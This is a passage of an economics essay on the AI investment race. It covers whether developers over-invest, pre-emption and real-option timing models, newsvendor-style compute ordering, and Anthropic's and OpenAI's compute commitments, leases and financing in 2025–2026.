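In the example with two developers, "too much" investment means more than would maximise their joint profit. But suppose revenue grows slowly because extra capacity makes AI cheaper, and the market price at each level of investment is what a customer would pay for one more unit. If we also count what customers gain beyond what they pay, the best amount to invest is $400 billion, so the racing developers are investing too little at $225 billion.

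If revenue instead grows slowly because the developers duplicate each other's work, and customers do not get cheaper or better services, the extra $125 billion is waste. The revenue figures are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how much of the spending produces services that customers would otherwise lack and how much produces rival versions of the same model.

The surplus in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report* is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service, so it leaves out customers' gains. The working paper's ratios of 1.5 and 3 compare investment with the socially efficient level, and they are sensitive to how much of the customers' benefit that level includes. The ratios are more persuasive as evidence of risk to investors and lenders, who are paid out of revenue, than as evidence that society is building too many data centres.

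Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) makes a broader case that AI investment is wasteful, using the business-stealing effect from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of growth. An innovator counts the profit it will earn but ignores the profit it destroys by making an older product obsolete. The article argues that AI developers now replace models before society has had full use of them. This does not show that developers spend too much overall, because they also ignore the benefits to customers and competitors, and either effect could be larger.

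Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of people competing through education. In the model, part of a person's income comes from productivity and the rest from being ahead of the average, which helps to capture monopoly profits. Not everyone can be ahead of the average, so if half the return to skill comes from being ahead, an individual's return on a little more education is twice society's, and everyone over-invests.

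Kuhle then treats AI developers like these students. If each additional step in a model's ability is worth much more than the one before, a developer may have no good reason to stop investing before it reaches its borrowing limit. Kuhle notes that Google had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026.

The argument depends heavily on returns that keep accelerating. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish economic research foundation Funcas, argues nearly the opposite, that scale, distribution, computing capacity and access to finance now matter more than marginal gains in intelligence. If that is right, developers can still reasonably race for capacity and finance, but a slightly better model would be worth less than in Kuhle's analogy.

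In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used the same spending to estimate how much growth it implies, and found between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative US economic growth by 2030. Their interpretation is hard to reconcile with the BIS's, because if a third of the investment comes from firms trying to take revenue from one another, the total overstates how much growth they expect.

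### How many winners there are

The BIS describes a market in which a few firms win most of the business. Whether that is true matters a great deal for the size of the waste. *The AI investment race* cites Derek Clark and Christian Riis's *A Multi-winner Nested Rent-Seeking Contest* (1996), which extends Tullock's model to several prizes. The contest picks one winner in proportion to effort, removes that firm, and picks the next winner from those remaining. With four equal firms and $100 million of prizes, the results are:

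| Number of equal prizes | Value of each ($ million) | Total spending by four firms ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 |

When every firm is certain of an equal prize, none has a reason to spend anything. With three winners out of four, the firms spend about half as much as they would for a single prize. The number of top places therefore matters less than whether there are enough for every firm still in the race.

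The evidence that only a few firms can compete is fairly strong. Funcas compares AI with cloud computing, where several companies may succeed but only if they can sustain enormous investment. *Capital and Industry*, an investor's essay, argues that the contenders among model developers are already set. When it was written, the largest technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, a fraction of what they spend now. Even with high entry costs, the remaining firms might share the market for decades, as the large cloud companies have, rather than one defeating the others.

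The lead among those firms has shifted. According to *The Warring States Period*, Alphabet trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of 2025, recovered with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and became a favourite with Gemini 3 Pro. The essay later describes Anthropic as arguably having the best model, but reports that the withdrawal and relaunch of Anthropic's Fable models confirmed customers' fears of losing access at short notice. Those fears give customers a reason to keep more than one supplier, which makes a single winner less likely.

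Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a lead is valuable. They have consistently caught up with the best closed models within months, according to *The Great AI Game* from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs. The institute nevertheless describes the contest between the United States and China as first-past-the-post. Both claims can be true if a few months' lead is worth far more to a government than to a company choosing a customer-service tool. Developers may also find ways to stop others from copying their models, and the institute expects the contest over copying to grow.

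A developer could lose its lead in model quality and still keep its customers. Kshirsagar and Chen think this is the most likely outcome in AI. Businesses build a developer's model into their own software, and replacing it takes work, so an established group of companies may keep its position even when better alternatives appear. Kshirsagar and Chen compare this to Google's position in search, but with much higher technical barriers to switching. A RAND report on artificial general intelligence frames the issue as whether an early lead becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance (a "decisive economic advantage") or proves temporary.

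Before customers have settled on a supplier, high switching costs raise the value of winning them and so encourage developers to spend more. Once customers have settled, an extra dollar wins over fewer of them, so developers have less reason to spend. Anthropic's market is closer to the early stage, because long contracts do not yet bind many of its business customers.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* warns that a developer with too little computing power at that stage would offer slower or less reliable services and risk losing users to competitors, including Chinese ones. This risk is enough to produce the over-investment in Tullock's model, even if several developers survive and none ever dominates.

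## When to invest: moving first against waiting to learn

The danger of losing users to better-supplied competitors is a reason to order computing power early. Uncertainty about demand is a reason to wait.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, which the developer cannot recover once spent. The centre's services will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability, and the developer will learn which in a year. Building now has an expected profit of $20 million. A developer that waits can build only in the good case, gaining $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the lost year of sales reduces that average by more than $20 million.

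Economists call the chance to build later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is a standard treatment. Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the two possible values were $220 million and $20 million, building now would still have an expected profit of $20 million, but waiting would be worth $60 million.

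*Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) starts from the case of a firm with no rivals. If a project's value grows and fluctuates at random, the firm should wait to invest until that value reaches β / (β − 1) times the cost, where β is a number above 1 that falls as volatility rises. With a discount rate of 5%, growth of 1.5% a year and volatility of 10%, the firm should invest in a $100 million project once it is worth about $176 million. At 20% volatility, the threshold rises to about $241 million.

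The formula assumes that the opportunity will still be there. In the data-centre example, a 50% chance that a rival takes the whole market during the year would halve the value of waiting to $20 million, no better than building now.

### What coming second costs

In a case without uncertainty, a facility costs $100 million today and 20% less each year. The first firm to build earns $90 million if it builds today, and $10 million less for each year of delay. The second firm nets $5 million no matter when it builds.

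| Year | Cost ($ million) | First builder's revenue | First builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 60 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 40 | 7.2 |

A firm sure of being first would build in year 4 and gain about $9 million. But a rival that expects this can build in year 3 and make $8.8 million, instead of the $5 million it would make by being second. The first firm can foresee that too, so it builds in year 2 and makes $6 million, just $1 million more than the second firm. Neither wants to build in year 1, when the first builder only breaks even. If the firms could build at any moment, the first would build at about 1.8 years, when being first and being second are both worth $5 million.

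When two firms compete, the threat that a rival will move first pushes the leader to build so early that leading is worth no more than following. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed this effect, known as rent equalisation, in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. They showed that it does not hold in general for more than two firms, so a market with several AI developers may still reward the leader. They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can hold off and adopt late.

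The early builder in this example would prefer to wait until year 4. It builds in year 2 only because its rival otherwise would, not to influence anyone.

### When both forces are at work

Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, combined the two forces in a model of a new market with fluctuating demand. Each of two firms can enter for 100, and the discount rate, growth and volatility are the same as in the 10% example above. On their numbers, a firm with no rival would wait until an index of demand reached 8.2. With a rival, the first firm enters at 6.3 and the second at 12.3. Competition therefore destroys only some of the value of waiting, since the first firm still enters above the level of about 5.2 at which it could expect to break even.

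The firms can also enter at the same time by mistake if demand jumps before either has built. If the index is already at 8 when the market opens, entering first is worth 39, entering second 28, and entering together only 14. Each firm wants to be first, and neither can be sure what the other will do. In the model's equilibrium, each enters with a probability of about 45%, and both enter at once about 29% of the time. Talking beforehand would not help much, because neither would accept second place without compensation, and the leader would have no reason to pay once it had built.

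*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) finds that rivalry can also make both firms wait longer than either would alone. In the model, two firms decide when to start research that could win the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once one starts, the other has less to gain from waiting, because it could lose the patent at any time. So the first to start gets only a short lead and sets off a costly race. If the lead is not worth that cost, both hold back. Mutual delay becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, when the discount rate is higher, or when the leader is less likely to succeed quickly.

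Firms that already sell in a market have another reason to wait, because an upgrade partly replaces profits they already earn. In an example from Huisman and colleagues, two such firms wait until the demand index reaches 24.6, twice the level at which one of them would upgrade if its rival could never follow. They would not wait this long if being the only firm with the upgrade were profitable enough, however uncertain demand was.

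Uncertainty determines whether firms race or wait only in the intermediate cases. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (Huisman and Kort, 1999) describes conditions under which firms race when uncertainty is low and wait together when it is high. It also shows that a race can make it rational to invest in a project with a negative net present value, one whose expected returns do not cover its cost, because letting a rival go first would be worse.

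These results give AI developers two reasons to wait, since they already sell models and demand for future ones is very uncertain. Their rapid building suggests either that they expect a large reward for leading or that demand already justifies the capacity. The timing models do not let us determine which. Most of these models also allow each firm only one investment, while AI developers add capacity repeatedly. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* allows repeated purchases, and its two firms still invest together, at the socially best date, if demand is volatile enough.

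Firms also have a reason to wait when a better technology is on the way. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), Huisman and Kort found outcomes ranging from a race to be first to an advantage for the second mover. *Strategic Technology Adoption Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements* presents a related model in which the result depends on how soon the new technology is likely to arrive. If it is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms race to adopt the old one. As early arrival becomes more likely, each firm would rather let the other go first, and when it is likely enough, both wait for the new technology. The prospect of new chips should have a weaker effect on AI developers, because buying this year's chips does not stop them from buying next year's.

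Dai and colleagues found long delays in investment when the second firm can enter more cheaply by learning from the first. This finding may describe AI models better than data centres. Open models soon catch up with closed ones, but the second company to build a data centre still has to pay for its own chips and power.

Other researchers have applied the timing models to dangerous technology. Tan (2026), for instance, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of coming second can outweigh the risk of a disaster that would hit every developer.

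### How much to order

A developer that decides not to wait must still choose how much to invest. In a stylised example Amodei gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast, $50 billion of compute serves customers who pay $150 billion. Each dollar spent on compute therefore gains $2 if customers use the capacity and loses $1 if it stands idle.

One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of using it is above one in three. At exactly one in three, the expected gain (a third of $2) equals the expected loss (two-thirds of $1). The developer should therefore order enough to cover demand with a probability of 2/3. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* derives the general rule, which is to cover demand with a probability of

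cost of being one unit short / (cost of being one unit short + cost of having one unit too many)

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 160 megawatts. The average is 100, but the developer should order 120. If each unit of shortage also loses the developer future business worth $1, being a unit short costs $3, the target rises to 3/4, and the order rises to 130 megawatts. *Shortage Penalty* works through the same change for a newspaper seller. The effect can be larger for products that soon become obsolete. In an example from Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products*, a firm expecting to sell 350 units should order 469.

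This calculation doesn't depend on changing a rival's plans. In the earlier example of three motives, a developer ordered 150 megawatts because it hoped a rival would scale back. The newsvendor rule gives the same order if losing a customer costs $9 for each unit of shortage, or four and a half years of the $2 profit. That loss is plausible when the customer is a business that would otherwise have built its software around the developer's model. Idle capacity also doesn't show that a developer wanted to intimidate anyone, because a developer that orders 120 megawatts without considering lost customers will still have spare capacity two times out of three.

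Rivals affect how much compute a developer should order, because they determine how much business it loses in a shortage. If every developer is short of chips, a customer turned away by one may have nowhere else to go and may come back later. But if a rival has spare capacity, the customer can leave for good. A large order by one developer therefore gives the others a reason to order more, whereas a pre-emptive order works only if they order less. Patel's answer to Amodei, that buying a trillion dollars of compute makes sense if a competitor is doing so, fits the newsvendor rule better than it fits pre-emption.

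Under the rule, a developer should also order more when spare chips have another use. If it can recover half the cost of idle capacity by renting it out or using it for research, it should order 136 megawatts, enough to meet demand with a probability of 80%. But the option to rent out chips also makes capacity less of a threat to rivals, as the earlier entry example showed, so it can increase spending while weakening its strategic effect. Research can absorb only a limited amount. Amodei argued that its returns diminish, so that at large scale each extra dollar for training is worth much less than the one before.

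### A bet that could end the company

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, which makes sense for a seller who can try again the next morning, but an AI developer may not get a second try.

Amodei's remarks imply three possible levels of annual revenue for Anthropic by the end of 2027. Two more tenfold years would bring the $1 trillion that he declined to order for. Fivefold growth would bring $250 billion, and if the second tenfold increase came a year late, revenue would still be $100 billion. A company that had bought compute for the first outcome would go bankrupt in either of the others, he said in the interview, which Fortune (2026) also reported. He gave no odds. If the three outcomes are equally likely and each dollar of compute can support $3 of revenue, two possible orders compare as follows:

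| Compute order ($ billion a year) | Profit if demand is $100 billion | Profit if demand is $250 billion | Profit if demand is $1 trillion | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 17 | 167 | 167 | 117 |
| 333 | −233 | −83 | 667 | 117 |

Both orders have the same average result, so any cost from losing customers makes the larger one look better. But the larger order loses money in two cases out of three. In the worst case, the loss is more than twice the year's revenue, and long contracts could repeat it year after year. Amodei noted that $1 trillion a year over five years would be a $5 trillion commitment. A hyperscaler with profits from other businesses can follow the newsvendor rule further than Anthropic can, even if both have the same forecast and view of their rivals.

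Amodei thought Anthropic was better protected against a wrong forecast than its competitors, because business customers are less fickle than consumers and its margins are higher. He also had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. Amodei had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look prudent, and he offered no evidence. But if he was right, those companies' orders would make a shortage more damaging for careful developers too.

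Waiting could still help a developer judge how soon revenue will arrive. Amodei was fairly confident that systems he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within a few years. He was much less sure how long the trillions in revenue would take to follow, and suggested anything from one year to five, though he was sceptical of five. Another year of sales data would narrow that range, but because of the lead time on new data centres, what a developer learned in 2026 would change its capacity only in 2027 or 2028.

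In his view, a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, because it must choose how much compute to secure before it knows demand. If so, a loss is weak evidence that the developer over-built on purpose.

### Options, phased orders and short contracts

A developer can reduce this risk by paying for flexibility. Suppose it can pay 20 cents now for the right to buy a unit of capacity later at the usual price of $1. If demand is between 40 and 160 megawatts and lost customers add no cost, the best plan is to order 64 megawatts outright and buy options on another 84. The developer can then serve up to 148 megawatts, compared with 120 under a fixed order, and earns about 12% more profit on average.

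The options would not deter a rival, though, because the developer must still pay the full dollar to use each of those 84 megawatts, just as it would without the deal. In the factory example, firm 1 could threaten firm 2 because it had already paid for its capacity. Only the 64 megawatts have that effect here, so a developer that cares most about surviving a bad forecast will commit less firmly than one that wants to discourage competitors.

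The developer could similarly order the $100 million data centre in stages, spending $20 million now to secure the land and power and the other $80 million once it knows the demand. If demand is weak, it abandons the project and loses $20 million. If demand is strong, it finishes on time and gains $80 million. The average gain is $30 million, compared with $20 million from building everything now and $40 million from waiting. Building in stages is better than waiting if the chance of losing the market during the year exceeds 25%. Weeds found that two research units under common control would also start one project early and the other later. Competing firms do not do this, because each fears what the other will do in between.

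Short contracts reduce the cost of ordering too little. If a developer could always rent chips at short notice for $1.50 a unit, a shortage would cost it only an extra 50 cents a unit, and it should order 80 megawatts in advance, which is less than it expects to need. But short-term supply is least reliable when every developer needs more chips at once. A developer that expects a general shortage will go back to ordering 120 megawatts or more, and if others do the same, fewer chips will be left to rent at short notice.

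## Compute: booking chips, power and data centres years ahead

A developer that does not want to depend on short-notice rentals has to order before its suppliers are fully booked. How far ahead it must order depends on the slowest step between a silicon wafer and a working data centre.

### From wafer to running cluster

A manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC builds the circuits of AI chips on silicon discs called wafers. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor in use. The finished chips go into servers, which need a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them.

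| Step | Rough time when the supplier has room | Who usually books it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor wafers | Three to five months | Chip designer, such as Nvidia or Broadcom |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | About six months | Chip designer |
| Packaging | Weeks | Chip designer |
| Putting up a data centre | One to two years | Cloud company, landlord or developer |
| Connecting it to the grid | One year to more than five | Owner of the data centre |
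| Installing and testing the servers | Weeks to months | Cloud company or developer |

When a chip factory is full, buyers wait for a slot, and a new factory takes years to build. An AI developer usually orders from a chip designer, which has reserved wafers, memory and packaging in advance and decides which customer gets the first chips.

Anthropic's wait for computing capacity has varied widely between deals. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs and expected more than a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, about 14 months later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The wait was much shorter for the capacity it rented from SpaceX. Anthropic signed those agreements between May and October 2026 and expected all the capacity by December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic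 AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX could deliver within months because it was renting out clusters it had built for its own AI work.

The site and power take the longest to secure, but chips cost the most. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025) gave an industry estimate of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, including about $35 billion for chips. A developer could therefore secure the site and power years ahead for less than a third of the total cost and decide on the chips later. This is the same staged ordering as in the earlier $100 million example, at 500 times the size.

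Lack of power can still delay data centres. Anthropic warned investors that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could delay grid connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Some data centres avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Anthropic reportedly committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in late September 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

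### How the contracts divide the risk

Under a take-or-pay deal, the developer bears the risk of weak demand. Suppose the minimum is $15 billion a year and Anthropic uses $9 billion of computing. It still pays the full $15 billion, so serving more customers on those chips adds nothing to its bill until its usage reaches the minimum. Take-or-pay capacity works like the pizzeria's oven, and a rival that knows the terms can expect price cuts.

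Other contracts leave more of the risk with the supplier. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, bills Anthropic only after Anthropic has accepted the delivered capacity. Lambda has a deal worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its data-centre lease in time, Tom's Hardware reported. Rivals should give such capacity less weight until the data centre is built.

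Anthropic obtains many of its Google-designed chips through equipment leases. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for one such lease. A company created for the deal will borrow the money, buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Anthropic's rent will repay the lenders. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which the company must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

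Lenders worry about what the chips would sell for if Anthropic stopped paying, so Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' value. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $100 is outstanding and the chips sell for $30, Broadcom pays $42.50 and the junior lenders lose the remaining $27.50.

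Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this guarantee and up to $29 billion under an earlier one for a $35 billion expansion financed by Apollo and Blackstone. Even so, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading the banks, some of which were nervous until the deal offered higher interest rates and they had further assurances about the guarantee, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*. The chips are part of the difficulty, because TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's processors, which more customers can use, according to an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA.

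Because of the guarantee, a rival should see the lease as a weaker commitment by Anthropic than its terms suggest. Neither side can cancel it unless the other defaults, but Broadcom would lose heavily in a default, so it has a strong reason to ease the terms if Anthropic gets into trouble. The guarantee does make it much more certain that the chips will exist. If Anthropic could not pay for them, somebody else would run them at a lower rent.

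Suppliers also lend to their customers and buy their shares. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent on a $125.2 billion lease, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The interest rate rises if Anthropic misses revenue targets. AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. A 25% profit margin on $20 billion of sales would cover the full $5 billion.

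AMD struck a different deal with OpenAI in October 2025. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in instalments that depend partly on how much AMD hardware OpenAI installs, up to six gigawatts. In effect, OpenAI gets a volume discount in shares. Both arrangements let a developer book more compute than its own cash would allow, and give the supplier a reason to want that developer to survive.

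### What Anthropic owes

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the registration document a company must file before selling shares to the US public. In it, Anthropic disclosed the total of its purchase commitments and leases for the first time. The total was about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, and roughly $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

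These are the largest deals with stated amounts:

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About 161 | Five years from delivery | Only on default |
| Google | About 121 | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
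| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | Serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 2034 | Most of it, if Lambda has no site in time |

They add up to about $644 billion, which leaves roughly $250 billion with other suppliers or in other agreements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that much of the full commitment relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure. Under that plan, partners provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing. Some of Anthropic's agreements last up to 20 years, so site leases probably explain why its payments run to 2045, long after the first chips will be obsolete.

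Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. A year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the next year's payments. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share sale in November raised about $79 billion for the company, based on figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and a private placement with six of its suppliers raised another $26 billion. Anthropic could therefore make these payments for more than two years without any revenue, if it had no other costs.

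By November 10 Anthropic's compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments would average $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, 1.7 times Anthropic's current revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

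Because Anthropic books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, much of what it used in the summer of 2026 came from orders it placed between the spring and autumn of 2025, when its revenue was at most $1.4 billion a quarter. A year later, quarterly revenue was 12 times as high, and Anthropic had to buy $5.0 billion of extra compute at short notice in one quarter.

Amodei had explained the caution behind those orders at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is low. In the earlier newsvendor example, the most profitable order covered demand two times out of three. A company that ordered only enough for its 10th percentile would run short nine times out of ten. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills in that scenario, in which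 case its cash reserves allow a larger order. Either policy makes a shortage more likely than the newsvendor rule does, and a company trying to deter rivals with spare capacity would adopt neither.

Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. Anthropic warned that its partners might fail to raise the money to buy the chips. Anthropic could then lose capacity it was counting on, and a rival that scaled back because of the $895 billion would have done so needlessly.

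### Why the totals differ

Readers of the news in autumn 2026 could find at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments, all of them traceable to its own disclosures.

| Total ($ billion) | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | September | Six partners in a confidential draft |
| 542–567 | October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion reserved for 2028–31 |
| 782–807 | October | Every deal named in the public filing, with estimates and maximums |
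| 895.4 | November 2 | Signed purchase commitments and leases |
| 900.9 | November 10 | The same, eight days later |

The lowest figure comes from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an account of the draft. Its amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX's AI business and AMD add up to almost exactly $518 billion. Anthropic was still signing deals, and between the draft and the public filing in late October, its agreements with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and its minimum with Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The Google minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the public filing and its first amendment.

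The October filing left the total blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals. Its estimate of $782–807 billion includes the AMD agreement and $125–150 billion for more TPUs. Anthropic leaves both out of its own total because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without them, the estimate falls to $637 billion. The gap between that and $895.4 billion is about $258 billion, which is larger than the original estimate suggests.

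The official total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic estimates it may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Adding that to the latest figure would give between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. The table of contractual obligations in the same filing comes to only $320.0 billion, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The purchase commitments figure is probably the best guide to how fast Anthropic's binding commitments have grown, because the company reported it on the same basis for the end of 2025, when it was about $55 billion.

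The most useful figure for a rival planning its next two data centres is how much capacity Anthropic will be running when they open. The headline totals are larger, but capacity that arrives in 2035 has no bearing on prices or model releases in 2028. The filing doesn't give this figure, because it lists dollars by year but not gigawatts.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so no comparable public document exists. Outsiders have had to rely on announcements, and the figures have changed a great deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

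The change is smaller than it looks, because the two figures cover different periods and such payments grow as data centres open. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion would mean $875 billion in the first five years, but if spending started slowly, the total for those years could be close to $600 billion. In April OpenAI still forecast 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $1.5 trillion to build at $50 billion a gigawatt. OpenAI does not have to raise that sum itself, because its partners own many of the buildings and chips and recover the cost in rent over several years. SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX were to share the cost of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan.

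The two companies' figures through 2030 are closer than the headlines imply. Anthropic has signed commitments to pay about $452 billion, not counting future orders. OpenAI has a target of about $600 billion, which includes orders it has yet to place. Because OpenAI can revise that target from one investor meeting to the next, it is a weak commitment in the economic sense.

The companies also differ in how many suppliers they use. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which drew on leaked accounts, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. OpenAI has since signed large deals with Oracle, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom. Broadcom now designs chips for OpenAI and Google, and expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

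Much of this money also appears in the cloud companies' accounts. Amazon spent about $131 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, Alphabet about $91 billion and Meta about $72 billion. Early in 2026 Alphabet planned to spend as much as $185 billion that year, and press reports put the combined plans of the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, at about $660–690 billion. The earlier total of $828 billion covers a different group, with SpaceX in place of Oracle. When Google buys chips to fulfil Anthropic's contract, the purchase counts towards Google's capital expenditure and the rent counts towards Anthropic's commitments, so adding the two would count the same chips twice.

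Suppliers expect the growth to continue. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. It knows its order book better than anyone else does, but it knows less about whether its customers will be able to pay, and it is guaranteeing some of their leases.

A cloud company's capital spending is a firmer commitment than an AI developer's contract to buy computing. Google's data centres will exist whether or not Anthropic pays, and Google can use them for its own work. A rival estimating how much AI computing there will be in 2028 would do better to add up capital expenditure than contracts. Contracts such as Anthropic's indicate who will have first claim on that computing.

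### Raising a rival's costs

Early orders can also hurt a competitor through foreclosure. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from raising a competitor's costs even if the competitor stays in business, because a competitor with higher costs charges more and sells less. The firm can profit straight away, whereas a firm that starts a price war has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. The strategy works if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

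That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because buying up a scarce input normally raises its price for everybody. In the earlier examples, two price-setting firms each had a unit cost of $30, charged $50 and earned $800. When firm 1 raised only firm 2's cost to $45, its own profit rose to $968, before subtracting what it paid for the purchase. But if both firms' costs rise to $45, each charges $60 and sells 30 units. Firm 1's price rises by $10 and its cost by $15, so its profit falls to $450.

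Booking early protects firm 1 from the increase. Suppose it contracts for 40 units of the input at the old price, and the market price then rises by $15. If it can resell what it doesn't need, each unit it uses still effectively costs it $45, because it could have sold that unit at the new price. Both firms again charge $60 and sell 30 units each. Firm 1 makes $450 on those sales plus $15 on each of the 40 units it booked, a total of $1,050.

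Reselling therefore earns firm 1 more than the $968 it made when only its rival paid the higher cost. Firm 2 also earns more, $450 instead of $338. An early buyer that can resell has little reason to hoard. It would gain just as much if someone else's orders had pushed up the price, so high profits from early booking are not evidence that the buyer meant to raise anyone's costs.

Raising rivals' costs also becomes less attractive when there are more than two developers. If OpenAI bought unneeded chips to make them scarce, Google would also benefit because it designs its own, and it would pay none of the cost.

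### Who went short

The clearest evidence that late buyers of chips paid more in 2026 is Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute. The company disclosed that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year deals, but not how much more. A premium of 13% would be enough to account for its entire $567 million operating loss that quarter, though a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

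Although its forecasts had been too low, Anthropic found several billion dollars' worth of computing within one quarter, and its revenue still grew by 47%. A start-up without access to that kind of money would have found this much harder, so early booking probably does more to keep small developers small than to hold back large ones. It is also unclear whose orders raised the price, since Anthropic was itself one of the largest early buyers and was competing for short-term capacity with companies whose forecasts had also been too low.

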